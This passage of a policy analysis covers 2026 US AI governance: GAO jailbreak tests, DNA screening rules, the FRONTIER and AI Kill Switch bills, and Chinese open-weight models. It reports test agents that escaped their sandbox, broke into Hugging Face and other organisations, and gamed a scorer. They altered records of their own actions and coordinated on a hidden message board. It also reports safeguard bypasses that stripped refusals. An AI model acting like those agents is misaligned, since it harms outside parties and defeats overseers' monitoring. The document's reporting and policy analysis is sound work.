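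None of the four companies rejected the findings, and all told GAO that they had strengthened their models and safeguards since the spring. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system and said it took the result seriously, but added that it could not verify GAO's work. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI said it welcomed the chance to respond, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release.

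GAO made no formal recommendations, but ended with "concluding observations", including a warning that misuse of AI is a growing risk to national and economic security. Hassan went further and said that an AI-assisted attack was a question of "when — not if" unless Congress acted. She will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January, and plans to hold one of its first hearings on the risks of AI.

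### How much the plans would help an attacker

GAO acknowledged that the information in the plans "wasn't new", but was concerned that the platforms had assembled it into a workable plan "within hours, rather than weeks or months". This is plausible, but GAO reported no comparison with people who had planned the same attacks using an ordinary search engine. It is therefore hard to say how much of the time saved was due to the chatbot and how much to the investigators' own skill.

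GAO's investigators could also ask a bomb squad commander whether an answer was right. A real novice would have to trust the chatbot or find its mistakes by trial and error, and might not notice a misplaced road until the day of the attack. But an attacker does not need every detail to be correct.

The investigators ran the test only once on each platform. One successful attempt to bypass a safeguard is enough to prove that it can fail, so the small number of trials does not undermine GAO's main finding. However, the tests are too few to show how often the safeguards fail or whether one company's are better than another's.

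Google's point about earlier models is fair, since all four companies had updated their products by November. But newer models are not necessarily safer. Although their safeguards may be harder to get past, a user who succeeds will get advice from a more capable model. Only a repeat of the tests would show which change matters more.

There is some evidence that people already use chatbots to plan attacks. According to authorities cited by ABC News, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. In September Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. These cases don't establish that AI increased the harm these people could do.

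### The June letter on synthetic DNA

On 4 June, two days after Trump signed the executive order on early access to models, a group of scientists, executives and former officials published an open letter to legislators about biological weapons. Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organised it. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang of Meta.

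The signatories wanted a law on synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and RNA). A laboratory can send a supplier a genetic sequence online and receive the physical material by post, which has made vaccine development and basic research much faster. But scientists published methods for rebuilding viruses from strands of DNA more than twenty years ago, so suppliers are also in a position to stop someone who wants to make a dangerous virus.

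The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) contains the full text. The signatories asked Congress to require suppliers to check each order against sequences of concern and confirm that the customer is legitimate before shipping. Makers of the machines that produce DNA would have similar duties. Suppliers would also keep records of orders so investigators could trace a threat that screening had missed. Many of the largest suppliers already did this voluntarily, through a consortium the industry formed in 2009.

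None of these safeguards applied to AI models. The AI executives described a danger to which their own products contribute, and asked Congress to regulate another industry. Leading DNA suppliers, including Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, also signed, which weakens the suggestion that the AI companies were shifting the burden. These suppliers have a commercial interest in a law that would bind competitors who skip the checks. Unlike safeguards built into a model, a supplier's checks can stop a dangerous order whichever model the customer used, including an open-weight one.

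Supporters also did not have to agree about AI. The letter's signatories included Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who co-wrote the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*. They pointed out that scientists and governments had for decades recognised the case for screening. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, that the idea was "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial".

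### What models add in biology

The letter's strongest evidence about AI was that models now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about difficult laboratory procedures, even in the virologists' own specialities. This suggests that a model could replace some of the expert advice a beginner would otherwise need. But carrying out a procedure also takes equipment, materials and manual skill, and a beginner may not recognise that an experiment has gone wrong.

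The signatories called the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed". They based their appeal on the trend, warning of a "real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would "meaningfully erode".

Scientists had told the *New York Times* in the spring that chatbots gave them advice on creating biological weapons. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). One expert compared the chatbots' protections to a "flimsy wooden fence", but others said that an attack would still take considerable expertise. Both views can be right, since weak safeguards matter less while the laboratory work remains difficult, but they matter more as models get better at helping with it.

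Past attacks give little guidance on the size of the risk. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a medical study that found biological agents accounted for just 0.02 per cent of terrorist attacks. A microbiologist who had worked at the Army's biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. That fits the idea that such attacks have been rare because few people have the skill to carry them out. If so, the low rate is not very reassuring, because AI might supply that skill.

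### What followed the letter

When the letter appeared, Congress was already considering the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would make suppliers screen their orders and customers. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had introduced it in February. By mid-November both chambers had bipartisan bills, but neither had become law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, writes that the legislation has an unusual combination of support from both parties and from industry but is held up by gridlock in Congress. A California bill would impose similar requirements within the state, according to The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, whose author had signed the letter and preferred a single federal standard.

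The White House issued a new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November. The letter was probably not the main cause. Trump had ordered the policy in an earlier executive order, and officials were 15 months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers.

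Under the policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier has to:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, with software that NIST has verified;
- verify its customers;
- report orders that raise concerns;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in a laboratory. Apart from limited offline use, new machines must run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

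These are real penalties, and the previous framework, from 2024, relied much more on suppliers vouching for themselves. But the policy does not cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who take no federal money. This is a serious gap, since someone planning an attack is unlikely to have federal funding. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

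*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), drawing on a report in *Science*, summarises other weaknesses that biosecurity experts found. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make DNA harder to misuse but worried about orders too short to need screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter existing DNA without ordering any. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. The policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funding. It does not take full effect until October 2027.

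### Why hacking drew stronger action

GAO's results came out too late to influence the decisions in June, but officials had been hearing about the problem for months, so ignorance does not explain the difference in treatment. On 17 March, Republicans on the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) asked GAO for a separate review of how AI was changing terrorism and what law enforcement was doing about it. On 22 April, researchers from the Department of Homeland Security let House members try jailbroken models and showed how easily someone could use them to build a bomb or plan an attack, according to a Politico story reproduced by the committee. In May, Reuters' *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* explained that the remit of Commerce's testing centre also included chemical and biological weapons.

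The evidence about hacking was better, because a tester can run an attack on a computer and see whether it works, while a tester who receives a plan for a bomb has to ask an expert. An anonymous official said in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* that Mythos found weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems, some of them within hours, during an exercise with American intelligence agencies. The official added that the model could not necessarily exploit the weaknesses as fast as it found them.

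Mythos Preview was also a sudden advance on earlier models in writing exploits, while GAO described no such jump in attack planning. All four of the most popular chatbots could already produce an attack plan, so delaying the next model would not have removed that ability. On biology, the letter's signatories were warning mainly about future models.

The June order probably focused on hacking mainly because of what officials could do with a delay, which would also explain their interest in who received a model first. Defenders who get a model early can repair their software, but they can't protect a hotel or a convention centre in the same way. Defences against a new disease, such as vaccines and better-prepared hospitals, take far longer to develop than the 30 days in Trump's order. In biology, suppliers can also stop an attacker after the model has given its advice, which is why the letter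 concentrated on them.

It does not explain Commerce's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which was a response to a jailbreak. GAO's investigators also got past the safeguards of widely used models and obtained a plan to kill people. If the jailbreak of Fable 5 justified an emergency order, officials should at least have explained why GAO's results did not. They could reasonably have said that the models had changed since the spring and that the information was available elsewhere. But Anthropic had argued much the same in June, and Commerce had not lifted its restrictions straight away.

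Part of the explanation is that the NSA, CISA and the Treasury all had responsibilities that Mythos directly affected, while the other dangers had weaker advocates inside the executive branch. GAO works for Congress and cannot restrict a product, and Hassan's party did not control the Senate when she requested the tests. Commerce's testing centre could have argued for action on biological risks, but it was losing influence to the White House and the intelligence agencies.

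Biology may not remain a secondary concern. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who worked on the DNA screening rules while in government, wrote in June that he expected a "Mythos moment" in AI and biology soon.

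## AI agents that broke into systems, and the bills in Congress

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of their hacking ability. Nobody had told the agents to attack those organisations. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, each of which would let a cabinet secretary stop a model in an emergency. Neither had become law by early December.

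### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) identified the cause as its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests to measure their full ability.

The models were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, in an environment with no direct internet access. They found a previously unknown flaw in software that connected this environment to outside sources of code, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's production database. They also used publicly exposed login details to get into four accounts on four other services. The agents had also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning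 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. Staff traced the attack to OpenAI's agents after an internal alert on 19 July.

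There had been earlier signs. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity linked to the message board, but on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test.

OpenAI first explained the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. But in August METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI agents, concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce answers without properly solving the problems, and they wanted the scorer to accept those answers as genuine. METR and Redwood Research identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on the board, and found that some 700 of these agents had joined the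 attack. Those agents also altered records of their own actions, which a developer would check to find out whether a test had gone wrong.

METR and Redwood had good evidence for their account of the attack, including about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' step-by-step reasoning. However, OpenAI had asked them to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July, and the trouble had started in May. OpenAI also did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the wording encouraged the agents to cheat.

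OpenAI deactivated the prototype, reported the flaw to the software's maker and tightened its controls on internet access during tests. It also began monitoring agents' reasoning and tool use more closely. According to its report, the agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time and computing power to work on a problem that might be impossible. Better-designed tests may therefore reduce the danger, though companies will not always know in advance which problems a new model can solve.

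### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The models had reached the internet while working in or with a test environment run by an outside company.

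One model got into a production database, and another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded. A third scanned about 9,000 targets, according to Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026). Anthropic urged other AI companies to search their records too.

On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude, according to KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. Anthropic's review had looked specifically for such cases and missed this one, so there are probably more than the five incidents that the two companies have disclosed. Britain's AISI had also recorded unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in its own tests that July.

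### Why vetting users would not have helped

The administration restricted GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to keep powerful models away from people who might misuse them. In the Hugging Face case, the users were OpenAI's own researchers. They were authorized to use the models and did not intend to attack anyone, so a background check would have cleared them.

Safety classifiers would not have solved the problem either, because OpenAI had deliberately run the test without them. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system Anthropic introduced in early September to monitor business customers for misuse without retaining their data. The system may catch a criminal with a business account, but the four Claude incidents happened in tests.

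Government review before release has a similar limit. Officials spent more than a month examining GPT-5.6 before OpenAI released it to the public, and the main attack on Hugging Face began the day before the release. The officials were studying what the model could do and how well its safeguards worked, not how OpenAI ran its internal tests. The prototype that led the attack was never meant for release, so a review before release would not have covered it.

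The break-ins happened in tests where the companies had asked the models to hack and, in OpenAI's case, had made them less likely to refuse. These incidents don't show that an ordinary Claude or ChatGPT user is likely to set off a break-in. But developers have to repeat such tests with each new model, and a more capable model will be harder to contain. Protecting outsiders depends on secure test environments, monitoring that catches problems in time, and someone able and willing to stop the agents.

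### From complaints to legislation

Since June, members of Congress had complained in letters and at a hearing that officials were using broad powers case by case, without clear rules. The agent incidents showed that there was also no federal law dealing specifically with frontier models that their developers had failed to control.

In support of the AI Kill Switch Act, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, pointed out that no law guarantees that a company can shut down a system that "slips out of human control" (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). By mid-September members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). The two House bills of 23 July are the most relevant here because they specify who could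 stop a frontier model and on what grounds.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors the FRONTIER Act. Its five original cosponsors include Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who had criticised the limits on GPT-5.6, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI has backed the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

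The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same figure as in Biden's 2023 order. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adds duties as developers get bigger:

- Every developer of such a model must publish a report on it by the time of release. It must also tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred.
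- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. It must regularly send Commerce a summary of the risks from its internal use of models.
- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which reports at least every six months.

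The auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, while the verification organisation has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the company's monitoring are good enough. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license verification organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or did poor work. This power matters because each developer would choose its own verifier, which gives verifiers an incentive to be lenient. The bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. This may persuade qualified firms to take on the work, but it removes another reason for them to be strict.

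The bill counts loss of control of a model as a "critical safety incident", with no exception for tests, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack. The agents' tampering with records might count separately, because the bill also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring. It exempts deception that a test was designed to produce, but ExploitGym was designed to test hacking.

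Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a risk that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, through means such as help with a weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or escape from control.

In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why there was no time. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding with supporting facts, and would last 90 days unless renewed. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke one could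 go to prison for up to ten years.

Under these rules, Lutnick would have had to send Congress the preliminary basis for the Fable 5 order within three days, give Anthropic the criteria for lifting it and, if Anthropic asked for a hearing, show the company the evidence. But the hearing would have been before Lutnick or an officer he chose, and no court could have reviewed a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until a final one replaced it. The actual controls lasted 18 days, so they could still have ended before a judge reviewed them.

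The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is the bill's main response to the complaint about improvised powers. Officials may be able to avoid the limit, because it applies only when they act for that reason. Lutnick's June letter cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would get the models. A future secretary could cite the same danger and argue that the law did not apply.

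Another weakness is that the under secretary may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Developers are learning to get more ability from less computing power, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Congress would then have to change the law to cover it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act is shorter and focuses on shutting models down. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Lieu argued that AI systems can "even resist human intervention" and that the government needs clear authority to shut them down. Moran said that AI should keep advancing as long as people can control it. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, support the bill, as does Steinhauser's alliance.

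The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. It covers companies that sell access to such a system and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. CISA would review these definitions within 90 days and then annually.

Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the system down completely. They would have 15 days to report an incident, five times as long as under the FRONTIER Act. Once a "covered incident" had occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these controls, acting through CISA's director and after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day.

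A covered incident could be unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. It could also be interference with a shutdown, concealment from monitoring, or a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The last three require no deaths or financial losses, so read literally, they could cover a customer service agent that hides a trivial mistake from its monitor. The bill reduces the risk of overreaction by requiring a proportionate response, which could be as mild as suspending one account.

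The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the incidents of 2026 all happened in tests. The exclusion is clearly meant to keep the government from shutting down a model each time researchers succeed in deliberately provoking bad behaviour. Homeland Security could argue that a test ends once the agents enter another company's database. The bill defines red-teaming as work in a "controlled environment", which would support this argument. But it does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could have replied that ExploitGym qualified.

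The introduced text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the breach, so the drafters were probably not thinking of this kind of accident. They could fix the problem by limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment.

Shutting down a widely used model can also do harm, for instance if a hospital depends on it. CISA would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing its rules, and could require companies to be able to move customers to a backup or an earlier version.

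### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would override some state laws and would not require evaluators to have a licence. The government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

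The comparison with the FRONTIER Act supports the advocates' position on licensing. An evaluator with no licence to lose has less to fear from approving a client's weak safeguards. But licensing could leave companies with few evaluators to choose from if the government is slow or hostile. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by delaying the duty to hire a verifier until a year after Commerce has licensed one that can take on clients.

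Anthropic has a better case on court approval. In 2026 the Pentagon had designated it a security risk and the Commerce Department had effectively taken two of its models offline, both without asking a judge first. Anthropic therefore has an obvious interest in requiring court approval, but the requirement would also protect its competitors. The drawback is that the government would have to prove its case when it knew least, because the developer would hold most of the evidence.

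In response to criticism of the state-law provision, Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite the provision. The company had accepted in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models, and the leaked bill showed how much proof it thought officials should need before blocking one.

### An imagined incident under each bill

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue maintains its own software using an agent that runs on a model the company also sells. On a Monday morning, engineers discover that the agent has broken into a regional electricity company to get more computing power. The agent can reach the grid's controls, but nobody has been hurt.

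| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the model | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | A court, at the government's request |
| What the government must show | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A covered incident has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Earliest order | Monday | Monday | When a judge rules |
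| When a court can review the case | After a final order, except for constitutional claims | As soon as the company petitions | Before the model is blocked |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would have until Thursday morning to report the incident to the Commerce Department. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would also have to tell law enforcement by Tuesday morning. The Secretary could act on Monday if a blackout seemed likely to cause harm on the scale the bill requires. The company could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request.

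The Homeland Security Secretary would not have to estimate casualties, because an agent pursuing an unintended goal inside a power company fits the definition of a loss-of-control scenario. The AI company would have until Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider and would get an answer within five days, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The weak point is the 15-day reporting deadline. The Secretary might hear about the incident two weeks after the engineers did, unless the power company or someone else reported it sooner.

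Anthropic's draft would require government lawyers to seek an order from a judge. Federal courts can issue emergency orders within a day, but the lawyers would need enough evidence to show how serious the danger was.

If the agent had instead broken into a small shop's computer and read some files, the Commerce Secretary could not stop the model because the likely harm would be far too small, but the Homeland Security Secretary still could. If the attack on the electricity company had happened during a hacking test, Commerce could act, but the developer could challenge Homeland Security's authority.

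A responsible developer would switch off the agent on Monday without waiting for an order. Emergency powers matter if the company refuses, disagrees about the danger or can no longer stop the model. OpenAI's main problem was that it did not know for a week that its agents had attacked anyone. Both reporting deadlines start only when a company learns of an incident, so they would not have helped during that week. The FRONTIER Act's requirement for outside experts to assess a very large developer's monitoring, including of its internal use of models, might have helped more than a kill switch.

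### The dispute over state laws

After attempts in Congress to block state AI laws failed, the FRONTIER Act offers a compromise in which states would give up some of their power over AI developers in return for federal rules. Unlike the White House's March framework, it would put a new federal official in charge of those rules.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases, and enforce laws that do not single out AI developers. State attorneys general could sign up to receive reports under the federal law and sue companies that broke it.

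The main target is laws like California's SB 53, signed in 2025, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The FRONTIER Act borrows SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, but is stricter in some respects. It gives companies 72 hours to report critical incidents, while SB 53 as signed gives them 15 days for most. It also requires very large developers to hire licensed verifiers, which SB 53 does not.

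Supporters of a national rule can reasonably argue that a model released in California is available in Ohio the same day. Fifty different audits of the same model would be expensive and probably add little safety. A single federal office could also see a pattern across several companies' incidents more easily than states with separate reporting systems could.

One argument for state laws is that states have acted while Congress has not. If Congress overrides those laws and the federal rules are weak, or a later administration does not enforce them, states would have to wait for Congress to fix the problem. The right of state attorneys general to sue reduces this risk because they could enforce the federal rules themselves, but it would not let them strengthen those rules.

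The federal duties apply only to developers above the computing threshold, but the limit on state law protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model, so a smaller developer could escape both federal and state rules on catastrophic risk. The word "new" might spare state laws that already exist, or it might refer to any duty beyond the federal ones, and companies and states would probably go to court over which meaning applies. The AI Kill Switch Act would not limit state safety laws, though it would keep companies' reports out of state public-records requests.

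### What the midterm elections change

Democrats won the Senate in the 3 November elections and will control its committees from January. Maggie Hassan will chair the Homeland Security Committee, which would probably handle a Senate version of the AI Kill Switch Act because the bill amends the Homeland Security Act. Her planned hearing on AI risks would be a good opportunity to question OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents.

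Maria Cantwell of Washington State, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, is in line to lead it. In October she published principles for regulating AI that include a role for federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The principles call for mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers, Stiffler (2026) reported in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*. They are much closer to the FRONTIER Act than to the administration's voluntary framework, and as chair she could decide which bills get a hearing and a vote.

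Republican support will still matter because most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and Trump can veto those that pass. Some Republicans want action. In September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's limits on state laws may attract other Republicans, since the White House has wanted such limits for more than a year, but they could lose the bill votes among Democrats who want states to keep their powers.

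The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then expires. Both House bills have sponsors from each party who could reintroduce them, but the new versions would have to start over in committee.

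## Chinese open-weight models and the case against restricting American ones

Rivalry with China pulled American policy in opposite directions in 2026. Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 partly over the risk that foreign military intelligence would get them, while Trump cancelled the first signing of the June order partly to protect the American lead. Customers who must wait for an American model, or who lose one without warning, may turn to a Chinese one. Most of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so a delay in Washington does not delay them.

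### The House chairs' report

On 20 November two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They looked at Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises some 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only when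 an independent developer recognised the base model.

The chairs concluded that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that American developers offered nothing comparable at the price. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). In the latest ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

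The chairs feared a repeat of what happened with Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap telephone network equipment spread despite a warning from Congress in 2012. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) argue that AI models would be harder to remove because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. Some Chinese developers already require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

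The report also covers security, citing researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. It also cites tests on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), in which about $4,400 of work cut the model's refusal rate for dangerous requests from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. In South Korea, an attacker who broke into several large banks in the autumn reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

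The chairs made 12 recommendations. They wanted to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also proposed an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models in a product for buyers. They asked Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to have agencies use their products, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

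Reuters had reported two days earlier that the administration might take the milder step of making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, to discourage that use without angering industry or Beijing. Trump had just returned from a friendly meeting with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

### What companies and open-source advocates reply

Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported that none of the three companies immediately answered a request for comment. Their answers to the investigators contain a partial defence. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, and the committees accepted that this greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could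 stop most of its other uses almost immediately.

These answers weaken the comparison with Huawei, because a telephone company needs its supplier for parts and updates, while Airbnb can keep running its copy of Qwen even if Alibaba stops publishing new versions. The chairs have a stronger argument about tracing the models, because Cursor's customers could not have known what they were using. A bill of materials would give customers that information without banning any models.

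The proposed bans would do little about hacking. An attacker can download GLM-5.3 whether or not a federal contractor may use it.

Supporters of open models value the independence that worries the chairs. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the company's chief technology officer gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also lists as benefits private hosting, adaptation and a base that a provider can't change or withdraw. After June, anyone who had built a product on Fable 5 could easily see the value of that last benefit.

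Z.ai applied the argument to cyber defence. When it launched GLM-5.3 in August, it said that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. The company withheld the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Washington was asking American developers for a similar but longer delay.

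Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests by Anthropic. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the $4,400 result in the House report also suggests that the safeguards are weak. Fasano and colleagues accepted that the model would also help defenders.

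Some people who follow open models closely had second thoughts, including Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on them. After a run of serious software flaws came to light in October, he wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that he thought the risks had started to materialise. But he took the strain on emergency responders as a sign that people were working hard to patch the flaws.

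### Do restrictions send customers to China?

The House investigation began in April, before Commerce had restricted any model, and Airbnb was already using Qwen. Price and control attracted these companies, so releasing the next Claude or GPT model a month earlier would probably not have won them back. The price gap can be very large. In one of AISI's simulated network attacks, a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

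The better argument against restrictions, which five senators made in their August letter, is about reliability. For a customer that needs the most capable model, an unpredictable shutdown is worse than a delay with a known end date. The argument therefore supports clear rules and short deadlines more than having no review.

An American open-weight model would compete more directly for customers like Airbnb. Amazon released the weights of one, Ergo, on 1 December. But such a model could not be part of the current early-access framework, and American officials could not withdraw it. The chairs' main remedy for dependence on China would therefore leave the government with less control over who uses powerful models.

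### The charge that Chinese companies copy American models

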